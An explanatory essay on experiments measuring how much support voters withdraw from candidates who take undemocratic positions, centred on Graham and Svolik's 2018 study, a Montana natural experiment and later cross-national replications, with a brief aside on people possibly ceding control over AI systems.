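# Do voters trade democratic principles for partisan and policy gains?

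## What it means for voters to check their leaders

Democratic backsliding happens when elected leaders weaken democratic institutions step by step. They leave elections, parliament and courts in place but tilt them in their own favour, mostly by lawful means. Voters can therefore still remove the leader at the next election, which they could not do after a military coup. Research on backsliding grew after the American presidential election of 2016, and much of it is about why voters so often choose not to remove these leaders.

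Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, quotes a standard definition of democratic backsliding as "the incremental erosion of democratic institutions, rules and norms" by elected governments. Each step is an undemocratic act, meaning an action or proposal that violates fair elections, civil liberties or checks on the executive. Examples include closing polling stations in areas that favour the opposition and prosecuting journalists who accuse a governor of misconduct. Many of these acts break no law, and defenders can usually find a respectable reason for each. Graham and Svolik point out in *Democracy in America?* (2020), for example, that supporters of strict voter-identification rules say the rules prevent fraud.

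Venezuela, for example, was one of the richest and longest-lived democracies in Latin America when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. According to Svolik's *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), Chávez first turned Venezuelan politics into a single contest between left and right over the economy, and then attacked democratic institutions one after another. He had wide support while he weakened them, and typically led his main rivals by double digits. Nicolás Maduro, who took over in 2013, went further. By 2016 the election commission leaned heavily towards the government.

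Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, also tried to count such cases. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom every year, downgraded countries from "Free" or "Partly Free" 197 times between 1973 and 2018. Svolik classed 88 of these as takeovers by the sitting executive and 46 as military coups. Most of the rest reflected instability, civil conflict or harsher rule by unelected governments. By the same coding, executive takeovers have made up four of every five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s.

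### The threat of losing supporters

In theory, elections protect democracy because leaders expect voters to punish them for breaking its rules. Suppose a governor expects to win a two-candidate race by 55 percent to 45. If the governor breaks a democratic rule and slightly more than one in eleven supporters switch to the opponent, the governor loses. A governor who foresees this will follow the rule, so no supporter actually has to switch. Graham and Svolik call democracy "self-enforcing" when politicians expect that enough of their own supporters would punish undemocratic behaviour to defeat them.

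Checking a leader depends on the leader's own supporters, because people who already vote for the opposition have no vote to withdraw. In a party system, these supporters are mostly members of the leader's own political camp, so the safeguard works only if enough voters will abandon a co-partisan, meaning a candidate or politician of their own party. Defection is a voter's refusal to support a politician they would otherwise have chosen. Punishment is the share of the vote that the politician loses because of the undemocratic act. In the example, defection by one supporter in eleven produces a punishment of five percentage points. If defectors stay at home instead of switching, it takes twice as many to do the same damage, because the opponent gains no votes. A governor who starts with 60 percent can lose one supporter in six to the opponent before the race is tied, so the same public attachment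 to democracy protects democracy less well where one party dominates.

Voters also have to act in time, because a leader who has already taken control of the electoral commission, the courts and the press may no longer be removable by a vote. Still, voting against a leader is much easier than resisting a coup. In surveys that Svolik cites, 73 percent of people questioned in Santiago in February 1973 opposed a military government. Chile had one seven months later, and anyone who resisted it risked prison, torture or death. Citizens who oppose an elected leader only have to vote for someone else, though they give up whatever that leader was offering.

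Some electorates have given up partisan or policy gains to check their leaders and others have not, and voters in the same country can do both at different elections. Yeung notes that Turkish voters punished the governing party in the 2019 election for mayor of Istanbul, then kept Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in office at a later presidential election. Polish voters re-elected President Andrzej Duda in 2020, then removed the allied Law and Justice party from government at the next parliamentary election, on a record turnout.

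### What people say about democracy

When pollsters ask, almost everyone says they value democracy. The political theorist Robert Dahl, whom Graham and Svolik quote, wrote of Americans in 1966 that "nearly everyone professes to believe that democracy is the best form of government." Throughout the 2000s, while Chávez was in power, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed with statements to the effect that democracy may have problems but is the best system of government. Why do people who say they are committed to democracy keep supporting leaders who weaken it?

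Svolik rejects two simple answers. The first is that voters do not notice because each step is small. But Erdoğan had led Turkey for more than a decade before Freedom House rated the country "Not Free", and the opposition and the press had complained loudly throughout. The second is that voters care little for democracy, but polls suggest otherwise. Neither rebuttal seems conclusive. The opposition's complaints may not persuade the leader's supporters, and the second rebuttal relies on polls whose meaning is in doubt.

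Doubts about such polls predate the research on backsliding. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested a common claim among political theorists, that democracy needs near-unanimous agreement on its basic principles. They interviewed one percent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, and asked whether they agreed with a series of statements. Five were abstract, such as "every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy," and between 94.7 and 98.0 percent of respondents agreed with each. Another ten applied the same principles to particular cases, such as whether a Communist who had legally won the mayor's office should be allowed to take it, or whether someone should be free to give a speech against religion.

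Agreement did not reach 90 percent on any of the ten questions. Majorities gave the undemocratic answer to four in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee. Education made the largest difference. The better educated gave more democratic answers to every question, but about three quarters of them in Ann Arbor and four fifths in Tallahassee would still have let only taxpayers vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects. That contradicts the principle of an equal chance for every citizen, which nearly all the respondents had endorsed. Two university towns do not represent the whole country, but Prothro and Grigg had chosen educated places and registered voters partly to give the theorists' claim its best chance, which makes the failure to find agreement stronger evidence against that claim.

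McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, took up the same question, using 1950s surveys of several thousand people to compare politically active "influentials" with the general public. Both groups overwhelmingly supported the abstract principles but supported specific applications much less, according to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*. The influentials also widely accepted the rules of the political game, while the general public had no consensus on them.

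In a podcast interview, The Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik disputes the idea that people like democracy in general but dislike it in specific cases. His counterexample is gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Almost everyone asked about this specific practice says they hate it, yet people accept it when it promises their own party a majority. On this view, people's support for a principle depends on whether they have to give something up for it, and even a very concrete question may not ask them to.

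In a March 1966 survey that Dahl discussed and Svolik revisits, Gallup asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad for the government to ban the Peronists, a popular movement with a redistributive, pro-labour programme, from future elections. The most educated respondents, who elsewhere tend to give the most democratic answers, were the least likely to oppose the ban. They were also better off and had more to lose from a Peronist victory. The survey shows only a correlation, but a conflict between democratic principles and self-interest explains it better than a lack of education would.

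### Inferring support from choices

Political scientists distinguish stated support for democracy from revealed support. Stated support is what people tell an interviewer, for instance by rating the importance of living in a democracy from 1 to 10. Revealed support is what one can infer from their choices when democracy conflicts with something else they want. For example, a Hungarian who wants as little immigration as possible might still vote against Viktor Orbán, the politician most opposed to it, because of his attacks on the press. That voter has shown that democracy matters more to them than immigration policy. The same vote would not show this if the voter already disliked Orbán's policies. Someone who stays with Orbán may still value democracy, but less than what they would lose if the government changed.

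On this account, people who are asked whether they support democracy know which answer is respectable, and the question leaves out the competing considerations they will face at the polls. Their actual votes are hard to interpret because real candidates differ in too many ways at once. Someone who voted for Orbán may have wanted lower immigration, thought the opposition incompetent, or believed it was just as undemocratic.

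The candidate-choice experiment is an attempt to get round this. It is a survey in which people choose between invented candidates whose traits the researchers assign at random. (Conjoint experiment is the name for the wider method of varying many traits at once to estimate how much each one sways a choice.) Svolik reproduces a sample pair from the American study with Graham, in which the candidates were running for a state legislature:

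| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race | 50, male, white | 40, female, white |
| Background | Business executive for 21 years | Lawyer for 8 years |
| Party | Republican | Democrat |
| Marijuana | Legal for recreational use, sold only in state-licensed dispensaries | Illegal for everyone |
| Schools | More state aid for all local districts | More state aid, with priority for poor districts |
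| Record | Sat on a panel that looks at how the legislature's staff offices are organised | Backed a plan for fewer polling stations in Republican areas |

The test is in the last row, where Candidate 2 has backed an undemocratic act. The line about staff offices is filler to keep the other line from standing out. The wording avoids phrases like "voter suppression" and leaves respondents to judge the proposal for themselves. A Democrat who wants marijuana banned has good reasons to prefer Candidate 2 and must give something up to vote against her.

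One such choice reveals very little, because a respondent who picks Candidate 1 may object to the closing of polling stations or may simply be a Republican. Researchers therefore compare many choices. Other respondents see a candidate like this lawyer, but with a harmless line in place of the one about polling stations. Because the researchers assign the traits at random, candidates with and without an undemocratic position are alike on average in age, occupation, party and policy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that candidates with harmless records win 50 percent of the votes against opponents with harmless records, while candidates with an undemocratic position win 44 percent against such opponents. The position itself must then have lowered their vote share by six points, give or take sampling error, and this drop is the punishment. It is measured for the group, since nobody can observe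 the same person making the same choice both with and without the undemocratic line.

Researchers can use the same logic to look for a partisan double standard, which means judging or punishing the same undemocratic act less severely when one's own party commits it. They assign the proposal on polling stations to Democratic candidates in some pairs and Republican candidates in others, always targeting the opposing party's areas, and compare how each party's supporters respond.

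Researchers can also vary how much voters give up by supporting the other party's candidate. Polarization, a wide gap between voters or between parties' platforms, increases that loss. If the two candidates in the table agreed about marijuana and schools, a Democrat could vote for the Republican and lose little in policy, but the loss would grow as their platforms moved further apart. Svolik's proposed solution to the puzzle is that polarization makes this loss too great for many voters who sincerely value democracy, and Graham and Svolik built a formal model and a national experiment around the idea. Random assignment can isolate the effect of one line in a description of an invented politician. Political scientists disagree about whether that effect measures commitment to democracy or predicts what people do in a real election.

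### The question about AI

A similar trade could arise as governments hand public decisions to AI systems. People might accept less human control over AI, meaning less ability for them and their representatives to understand, correct and overrule these systems, in return for convenience or for decisions that go their way more often. If they did so repeatedly, the result could resemble gradual disempowerment, a hypothesized process in which people lose influence over institutions bit by bit as AI takes over the work those institutions need people to do. It is uncertain how far the evidence about voters and politicians applies to this choice, partly because a voter who regrets backing a politician can usually name the person to vote out.

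## The 2018 Yale experiment on undemocratic candidates

In 2018 Milan Svolik and Matthew Graham, then a doctoral student at Yale, set out to measure how many votes an American politician loses by breaking a democratic rule. This is hard to observe in established democracies, because politicians who fear losing votes tend to obey the rules. In a 2019 draft of the article, Graham and Svolik give this as a reason for using invented candidates, who can take positions that voters in such countries rarely encounter. They based the experiment on a formal model of a single voter, which yields an exact prediction about polarization, and then looked for the same pattern in a real election in Montana.

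### The voter's calculation

The model places voters and candidates on a line that represents a policy issue, such as taxation, with 0 at the far left and 1 at the far right. Voters like a candidate less the further the candidate's platform lies from their own favourite position, and less again if the candidate commits an undemocratic act. Graham and Svolik write a voter's payoff from a candidate, for a single issue, as

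payoff = −α(x − p)² − δM

Here x is the voter's favourite position, p is the candidate's platform, and the weight α is how much the voter cares about the issue. M is 1 if the candidate has committed an undemocratic act and 0 if not, and δ (delta) is the penalty the voter attaches to the act. With several issues, the voter multiplies each squared distance by its own weight and adds up the results. The voter picks the candidate with the higher payoff.

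The model assumes that all voters dislike undemocratic acts, whichever party commits them, and differ only in what they want from policy. Svolik has some evidence for the first assumption, which would be a poor one if many people wanted their own side to rig elections. He told The Democracy Paradox that after similar experiments in about 20 countries, he had found hardly any group of voters that rewards such acts.

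Suppose the right-hand candidate, with platform R, commits an undemocratic act and the left-hand candidate, with platform L, does not. A voter still prefers the right-hand candidate if

−α(x − R)² − δ ≥ −α(x − L)²

or, after moving the terms around, if

α[(x − L)² − (x − R)²] ≥ δ

The left side of this inequality is what the voter gains in policy by staying with the right-hand candidate. The voter stays as long as that gain is at least as large as the penalty. Multiplying out the squares turns the gain into 2α(R − L)(x − m), where m is the midpoint between the platforms, so the condition becomes

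x ≥ m + δ / (2α(R − L))

The swing voter is indifferent between the two candidates. When neither candidate has acted undemocratically, the swing voter is at the midpoint between their positions. An undemocratic act by the candidate on the right moves that point to the right by δ / (2α(R − L)), and every voter between the old point and the new one defects.

For example, suppose that voters' favourite positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that α is 1 and that δ is 0.1. With platforms at 0.3 and 0.7, the gap between the candidates is 0.4. The swing voter's position shifts by 0.1 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.625, and the right-hand candidate's vote share falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, a punishment of 12.5 points. If the platforms are at 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the gap doubles to 0.8, the swing voter's position shifts by only 0.0625, and the punishment is 6.25 points.

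In the moderate race, a voter at 0.6 is 0.1 away from the right-hand candidate and 0.3 away from the left-hand one. The squares of those distances are 0.01 and 0.09, so staying with the right-hand candidate is worth 0.08 in policy. That is less than the penalty of 0.1, so the voter defects. In the polarized race the distances are 0.3 and 0.5, the squares are 0.09 and 0.25, and staying is worth 0.16, so the voter stays. The voter likes both candidates less than before because both have moved away, but the left-hand candidate's appeal has fallen more. Doubling the gap between the platforms doubles what each voter gives up by defecting, so the cutoff for defecting is half as far from the midpoint and half as many voters defect.

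Every voter in both races attaches the same penalty to the undemocratic act, but only one in sixteen changes sides in the polarized race. A small loss of votes therefore does not show that few people care about democracy.

Stronger feelings about policy have the same effect as platforms that are further apart, so doubling α halves the punishment. The spread of voters also matters, because only those near the centre defect. In a simulation, Graham and Svolik held the platforms fixed and moved voters from the centre towards the two ends, and the share who defected fell from 28 percent to 6 percent. Mixed preferences help democracy in this model, because someone who agrees with one candidate about taxes and the other about immigration sees little difference between them overall, and so gives up little by punishing either.

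A short formula can't list all of voters' reasons, so the full model adds a random term to the payoff. People then become gradually more likely to stay with a candidate as their policy gain rises, rather than switching sharply at the swing voter. Those who would otherwise have narrowly preferred the offending candidate are the most likely to leave. The random term also lets researchers estimate δ and α from people's choices.

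### How the experiment worked

Graham and Svolik ran the experiment as an online survey of American voters in August and September 2018. In late August, respondents rated 16 policy platforms, four each on state income tax, school funding, immigration and marijuana, by how close each came to their own views. The tax platforms ranged from higher taxes on companies and on households earning over $250,000 to abolishing the state income tax. Respondents also judged how democratic various political practices were. One to three weeks later, 1,691 of them returned and made 16 choices each between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The delay made the earlier questions less likely to influence the choices, but it also meant that more than four in ten of those invited back did not take part.

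Eleven of the 16 choices belonged to the main design. In four of these, both candidates had harmless records. In the other seven, one of the two had taken an undemocratic position, which the researchers drew at random from a short list. The candidate had either:

- backed new district boundaries worth two (or ten) extra seats to the candidate's own party, although its support in the polls had fallen;
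- backed a cut in the number of polling stations in the other party's areas;
- said that a governor of the candidate's party should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate;
- said that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed;
- said that the governor should prosecute journalists who accuse him of misconduct without naming their sources;
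- said that the governor should ban rallies in the state capital by far-left groups (if the candidate was a Republican) or far-right groups (if a Democrat).

Most of these positions are mild, and some describe things a state government can lawfully do. The researchers wanted violations that resemble the small steps of real backsliding and that either party could plausibly attempt. In the article's *Appendix* (2018), Graham and Svolik give recent American precedents. Martin O'Malley, a former Democratic governor of Maryland, admitted that he had hoped the state's new district map in 2011 would move a seat from the Republicans to the Democrats. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, encouraged states to ignore the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. But Graham and Svolik knew of no recent American prosecution of journalists as flagrant as the one in the survey.

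Candidates without an undemocratic position had one of seven neutral lines instead, none of which measurably changed a candidate's share of the vote. The punishment for undemocratic positions must therefore come from what those lines describe rather than from the addition of an extra line.

In the August survey, the vast majority of respondents had rated the practices used in the experiment as undemocratic. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers replaced their own classification with each respondent's rating of how undemocratic an act was.

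### What an undemocratic position cost

When both candidates had harmless records, each won 50.0 percent on average, as must happen with random assignment. When one had taken an undemocratic position, that candidate's share fell by 11.7 points to 38.3 percent, a loss large enough to turn a comfortable lead into a clear defeat. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss (a range that allows for sampling error) was 10.0 to 13.5 points.

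The penalty varied somewhat with the undemocratic position. Graham and Svolik found that candidates lost the most support, 16.1 points, for wanting to prosecute journalists, and 14.1 points for wanting to ignore court rulings. They lost 10.6 points for supporting gerrymandering to gain two extra seats, 10.5 for supporting rule by executive order and 10.2 for supporting a ban on rallies. Respondents therefore reacted most strongly to the position with the weakest American precedent, and less strongly to gerrymandering, which American parties practise regularly.

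Two of each respondent's 16 choices included a candidate who had been convicted of underpaying federal income tax or was reported to have had several extramarital affairs. Candidates lost more votes for either scandal than for undemocratic positions. Among respondents who found the two candidates' policies about equally attractive, a candidate lost roughly 20 points for a scandal and roughly 13 for an undemocratic position, according to the detailed results in the appendix.

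This comparison probably understates voters' concern for democracy a little. A conviction is a court's finding, whereas the undemocratic candidates had only supported a plan or said what a governor should do, and the survey described their positions in deliberately bland language. The comparison still suggests that voters treat an attack on democratic rules as one of several faults a politician might have.

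The 11.7-point average also depends on how the researchers built the candidates. They assigned policies at random and independently of party, so a Republican could favour higher taxes on the rich and a Democrat could want to abolish the income tax. Many pairs were therefore about equally attractive to the respondent, which is when the model implies that voters punish most readily. Consistent with this, the punishment was 12.9 points when the candidates' policies were about equally close to the respondent's, and 3.0 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, when one candidate was much closer. The same person could face a near-tie in one choice and a large difference in the next, so these figures do not compare moderate people with extreme people.

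To see what might happen in a more typical American race, Graham and Svolik discarded the less realistic pairs in stages.

| Choices included | Punishment, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Only a Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| Also, the candidates' platforms differ | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| Also, the Republican is to the right of the Democrat on both economic and social policy | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

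The punishment shrinks as party and policy line up, as the model predicts. The last figure, 3.5 points, is the study's best-known result and its least certain. Its interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly ten points, so the data are consistent with anything from no punishment to almost as much as in the full sample. The 2019 draft put the same quantity at 5.5 points. It seems safer to say that the punishment in realistic races is probably small than to rely on the 3.5-point estimate.

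If taking an undemocratic position loses a candidate about 3.5 points of the vote, few American politicians would be defeated for it. When those points go to the opponent, the margin shifts by about seven points. Only 5.1 percent of districts for the US House of Representatives had a margin that narrow in 2016, and 15.2 percent did in 2018. In the other districts, the leading party's candidate could have taken such a position and still won.

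News coverage misreported the same figure as showing that only 3.5 percent of Americans care about democracy. In *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding?* (2020), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, Graham called such coverage "destructive" and said that people may care about something even if it does not change their vote. The model supports this, as the example with one defector in sixteen shows. The article contributed to the misreading by summarising its main finding as "Americans value democracy, but not much".

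### Leniency towards one's own party

In races between a Democrat and a Republican with harmless records, 63.1 percent of partisans chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate had taken an undemocratic position, 54.8 percent did. This is a drop of 8.3 points among all partisans, but 37 percent of them preferred the other party's candidate anyway and had no support to withdraw. To find the rate of defection, Graham and Svolik divide the drop by the share who would otherwise have supported the co-partisan:

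(63.05 − 54.76) / 63.05 = 0.131, or 13.1 percent

Slightly more than one in eight supporters therefore defected. Defection at that rate would unseat a governor who starts with 55 percent of the vote, but not one who starts with 60 percent.

Partisans who had crossed party lines were more likely to defect than those who backed their own party's candidate. When the other party's candidate took an undemocratic position, the share of partisans supporting that candidate fell from 37.0 percent to 24.4 percent, a defection rate of 34.1 percent. Part of the difference must arise because people who cross over are less attached to the candidate, so the two rates alone do not prove a double standard.

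The 13.1 percent figure also probably overstates what would happen in a real election. Only 63.1 percent of respondents backed their own party even when it had done nothing wrong, because the random policies often gave them good reason not to. Graham told the Niskanen Center that real attachments to parties are often much deeper than any created by a few lines of text about an invented candidate.

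Undemocratic positions lost candidates less support among strong partisans than among weaker ones. Among strong Democrats, an undemocratic position reduced support for the Democratic candidate from 66.5 percent to 59.6, so the candidate still won easily. Among independents who lean towards the Democrats, support fell from 57.1 percent to 44.4, and the candidate lost. Republicans showed a similar pattern. Overall, undemocratic positions reduced support by 9.9 points for Democratic candidates and 10.9 for Republican ones, a difference well within sampling error.

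Some of the strongest supporters may protest by staying at home. The study's vote shares show which candidate respondents preferred, and Graham and Svolik asked separately whether they would turn out. The more strongly respondents preferred a candidate with an undemocratic position, the more likely they were to choose to abstain, which hurts the candidate half as much as voting for the opponent.

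Voters punished undemocratic candidates somewhat more in contests within one party, where they could choose another candidate from the same party, than in contests between parties (13.3 points against 10.4). This difference probably overstates how well primaries guard against such candidates, because most of the punishment within parties came from supporters of the opposing party, whom most states do not allow to vote in that primary. Even when their own party was certain to win, partisans were more forgiving of its candidates than outsiders were.

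To measure this leniency separately from party loyalty and policy, the researchers added a parameter, π, to the model and multiplied the penalty δ by (1 − π) when the candidate belonged to the voter's own party. Voters punish both parties equally if π is 0 and punish only the other party if it is 1. Graham and Svolik estimated π at 0.484, with a confidence interval from 0.358 to 0.605, so an undemocratic act counts about half as much when a co-partisan commits it.

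In the earlier example, this would cut the penalty from 0.1 to about 0.05 for the candidate's own partisans. If everyone to the right of the midpoint belonged to the right-hand candidate's party and nothing else changed, the punishment would drop from 12.5 points to about 6.5 in the moderate race, and from 6.25 to about 3.2 in the polarized one. Polarization and the double standard together therefore reduce the punishment more than either does alone. The estimate shows how lenient partisans are, but not why. For example, they may not see their own side's acts as undemocratic.

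The researchers used the same method to compare four influences on voters' choices, expressing the effect of each as a share of the total. Social policy accounted for 32.8 percent, economic policy for 27.1, party for 22.0 and democracy for 18.1. The last figure is the share of influence that candidates' democracy positions had among those four considerations, not the share of voters who put democracy first. It also depends on what the researchers put in the survey. Harsher violations would presumably have raised it, and more extreme policies would have lowered it.

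The researchers estimated that the typical respondent would accept an economic policy about half the length of the scale further from their ideal to avoid an undemocratic candidate, and nearly as much on social policy. An undemocratic position counted for about four fifths as much as the party label, so a typical voter would still choose their own party's undemocratic candidate if the two candidates differed in no other way. In American elections, voters usually prefer their own party's policies as well, so their concern for democracy would have to outweigh party and policy combined for them to switch.

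### Montana, May 2017

Respondents' choices between invented candidates had no real consequences, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In May 2017, Montana held a special election for its only seat in the US House. Greg Gianforte, a Republican businessman, faced Rob Quist, a Democrat and former musician. On the evening before the vote, Gianforte assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian*, who had repeatedly asked him about health care. The attack dominated the news that night, and by morning the state's three largest newspapers had withdrawn their endorsements of Gianforte. He still won, with 50.2 percent of the vote to Quist's 44.1 percent.

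Most Montana voters had cast their ballots before the assault. Absentee ballots made up 73 percent of the total, and election officials had already received more than nine in ten of them. Only people who voted on election day could take the assault into account. This created a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control expose one group to an event but not another.

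Absentee and election-day voters differ in other ways, so Graham and Svolik compared how much each group's vote had changed since the November 2016 House election. They contacted officials in all 56 counties and found five that had counted absentee and election-day ballots separately in both years, which gave them 87 precincts. After they adjusted for precinct differences such as average age, the Republican share of the two-party vote had fallen by 4.8 points among absentee voters and by 8.4 among election-day voters. The absentee decline reflects changes in the race unrelated to the assault. The additional 3.6-point decline among election-day voters is the estimated punishment for the assault, with an uncertainty range of roughly one to six points.

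The method assumes that without the assault the two groups would have shifted by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, so the researchers looked at earlier elections. In 41 precincts, the two groups had shifted by nearly the same amount between 2014 and 2016. When the researchers used only those precincts, the estimate was 4.2 points.

The punishment also depended on how Republican a precinct was. The estimates imply a loss of about 8 points where the parties had been evenly matched in 2016, about 5 where the Republican had won 60 percent, and none where the Republican had won about 76 percent. This matches the prediction that stronger partisans forgive more. The evidence is limited, because only nine of the 87 precincts had voted less than half Republican. It also describes precincts, while the prediction is about individual voters. Graham and Svolik partly fill this gap with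 a separate national survey, in which Republicans in more Republican counties tended to be stronger partisans.

Gianforte won the seat despite the assault, and its timing does not fully explain why. Losing 3.6 points among the roughly one quarter of voters who voted on election day reduced his share of the statewide two-party vote by about one point. If absentee voters had known about the assault and reacted the same way, he would have lost about two and a half more points and still won narrowly. This estimate assumes that the five counties resemble the rest of Montana and that a few more days of news coverage would have made no difference.

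### Whether an assault tests commitment to democracy

The article treats the assault as a sign that Gianforte lacked respect for a free press, or "at minimum" that he was unfit for office. Because voters could have read it either way, their votes don't show how much they would give up to protect a democratic institution. Those who abandoned Gianforte may have wanted to defend journalism, but may equally have disliked violence or a bad temper. Those who stayed with him may value press freedom highly and have seen the assault as a personal outburst that threatened no newspaper and changed no law.

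Graham conceded to the Niskanen Center that the assault is "not as clearly undemocratic" as the positions in the survey. He argued that it was still political violence and showed contempt for the press, and that the model applies to any serious fault in a candidate. The second argument is sound, but it limits what the Montana result can show. In the survey, tax offences and affairs lost candidates more support than attacks on democracy did. Voters who would not punish undemocratic acts at all could therefore still produce a loss of 3.6 points if they dislike politicians who attack people. Because this figure and the 3.5 points from realistic match-ups in the survey measure reactions to different things, their closeness does not confirm the survey's finding.

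The Montana case does support the more general claim that voters overlook a candidate's faults more readily when they have more to lose from the other side winning. Graham and Svolik also cite a study by the political scientist Andrew Eggers of the 2009 British scandal over members of parliament's expenses, which found that voters punished the politicians involved less severely in districts where more was at stake. That scandal also had little to do with democratic rules. A closer test would need a candidate who attacked a court or an election office after many people had already voted, and researchers cannot arrange that.

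## The same test in other countries and with other rewards

Political scientists have repeated the candidate-choice experiment in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, adapting the parties, policies and undemocratic acts to each country. Undemocratic candidates nearly always lose votes, but they can often make up the loss by offering voters something else. Some newer experiments test rewards other than party and policy, such as competence, or toughness when war threatens.

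A reward can keep voters loyal in two ways. It may outweigh the violation, so that the voter minds the undemocratic act as much as ever but gets enough in return. Or it may lead the voter to discount the violation, so that the same act counts for less when this candidate commits it. Suppose a voter scores candidates out of ten, gives an ordinary candidate 5 and takes off 2 points for an undemocratic act. A candidate with a good economic record starts at 8. If the act lowers that score to 6, the voter still prefers this candidate to an ordinary rival who obeys the rules, because the record outweighs the violation. If the score falls only to 7, the voter has also discounted the violation.

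What an opposition can do depends on whether the reward outweighs the undemocratic act or makes the voter discount it. If the reward only outweighs the act, a democratic rival with an equally good record would win this voter by 8 points to 6. The more the voter discounts the act, the less the rival gains by obeying the rules. Graham and Svolik's model includes both effects, since policy can outweigh a fixed penalty and a separate leniency parameter discounts the act when a co-partisan commits it.

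### Competence, party and policy in five countries

In *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (2022), Kristian Frederiksen asked whether voters are more willing to excuse undemocratic behavior by competent politicians. In autumn 2020, about 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea each saw ten pairs of invented candidates for president or prime minister. Every candidate had a party, two policy positions, and good, bad or neutral reputations for handling the economy and for fighting corruption.

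Each candidate had also taken either an undemocratic position or its democratic opposite. In the Mexican version, undemocratic candidates said people could legitimately fight political opponents in the streets if provoked, backed fewer polling stations in areas that supported other parties, said the authorities should ignore rulings by judges appointed by opposing parties, or called it acceptable to harass journalists who would not reveal their sources. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for each candidate on a five-point scale. Ratings suit this question better than a simple choice because they show how much an undemocratic position hurts a candidate, even one who would still win.

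Competence raised support and undemocratic behaviour lowered it, but neither changed the effect of the other. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023) reproduced this result in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*. Among candidates with the worst reputation for competence, the chance of getting the lowest rating, "very unlikely" to receive the respondent's vote, was about 26 percent for a democratic candidate and 30 percent for an undemocratic one. Among those with the best reputation, it was about 16 and 20 percent. The penalty was about four percentage points for both groups, which is evidence against discounting. But a competent undemocratic candidate was still less likely to get the lowest rating than an incompetent democratic one. The finding also held when Brailey and colleagues removed the fastest and slowest respondents, and when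 they used only each person's first two pairs of candidates.

Frederiksen then looked at party and policy in the same data. According to his dissertation summary, *Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians* (2023), both raised support for a candidate without reducing the penalty for undemocratic behaviour. If anything, the penalty was slightly larger when respondents agreed with the candidate on policy. This is further evidence that rewards outweigh violations.

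The result on party conflicts with Graham and Svolik's estimate that an undemocratic act counts about half as much when a co-partisan commits it. Frederiksen suggests that pessimistic conclusions come mainly from observing that party has a larger effect than democracy. That seems right about much of the literature, but Graham and Svolik separately estimated how much a shared party reduces the penalty for an undemocratic act. The five-point scale may explain some of the disagreement. Respondents who give the lowest rating to every candidate from a party they detest cannot rate one lower for an undemocratic act. This would shrink the measured penalty for the other party's candidates and could hide some leniency towards candidates from the respondents' own party.

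### What offsets the punishment in Poland

The largest European test was an online survey of 10,001 people in Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine in October and November 2021. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, worked with Svolik on the survey, which Avramovska, Lutz and colleagues describe in *How democratically elected politicians get away with autocratizing their country*. Each respondent chose 20 times between two candidates. Each candidate had a party, two policies and one other position, which was either neutral or undemocratic. The undemocratic positions included steering infrastructure money to districts that had voted for the candidate's party and encouraging supporters to violently disrupt opponents' rallies.

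Undemocratic candidates lost 7.8 points on average. The loss was largest in Sweden (10.0 points) and Poland (9.2) and smallest in Spain (5.9). Such candidates lost 11.7 points in the 2018 American experiment, but respondents there judged a different list of acts, so the gap does not show that Americans care more about democracy. In Europe too, the size of the loss depended heavily on the act. Candidates lost 12.2 points for encouraging violence at rallies and 5.0 for wanting to ban foreign funding of critical labour unions. Those who wanted to prosecute journalists who accused the head of government of corruption lost 18.2 points in Poland but only 3.0 in Spain.

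Poland's high figure is surprising, because the governing Law and Justice party had weakened the courts and kept much of its support. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's chapter on Poland compares the average punishment with what a candidate gained by offering respondents something they wanted:

| What the candidate offered | Gain, in points | Net effect after the 9.2-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's favourite party | +29.2 | +20.0 |
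| Favourite policy on same-sex couples' rights | +11.2 | +2.0 |
| Favourite policy on taxes and the environment | +8.3 | −0.9 |
| Favourite policy on immigration | +7.5 | −1.7 |
| Favourite policy on defence | +6.8 | −2.4 |
| Favourite policy on taxes and education | +5.8 | −3.4 |

The gain from party was about three times the loss from the undemocratic position, and only one of the policies fully offset that loss. The foundation's researchers describe this as voters "forgiving" undemocratic behaviour, but the table shows only that party outweighs the violation. It adds an average loss to an average gain, and that sum would be the same whether or not the party's supporters minded the violation less.

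Policies that offset the punishment for an undemocratic position in one country did not always do so in another. In Estonia, the favourite policy on same-sex couples gained a candidate 17.8 points, more than twice the loss from an undemocratic position. The favourite immigration policy more than made up for the loss in Germany and Sweden but not in Poland. Across the seven countries, economic policy generally offset less of the loss than policies on immigration, minority languages or same-sex couples.

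### The contests that an average hides

The average punishment for undemocratic candidates includes candidates the respondent would never have supported, as well as contests within one party. A governing party's fate depends on a narrower set of contests, in which its own supporters must choose between their party's undemocratic candidate and a democratic opponent from another party.

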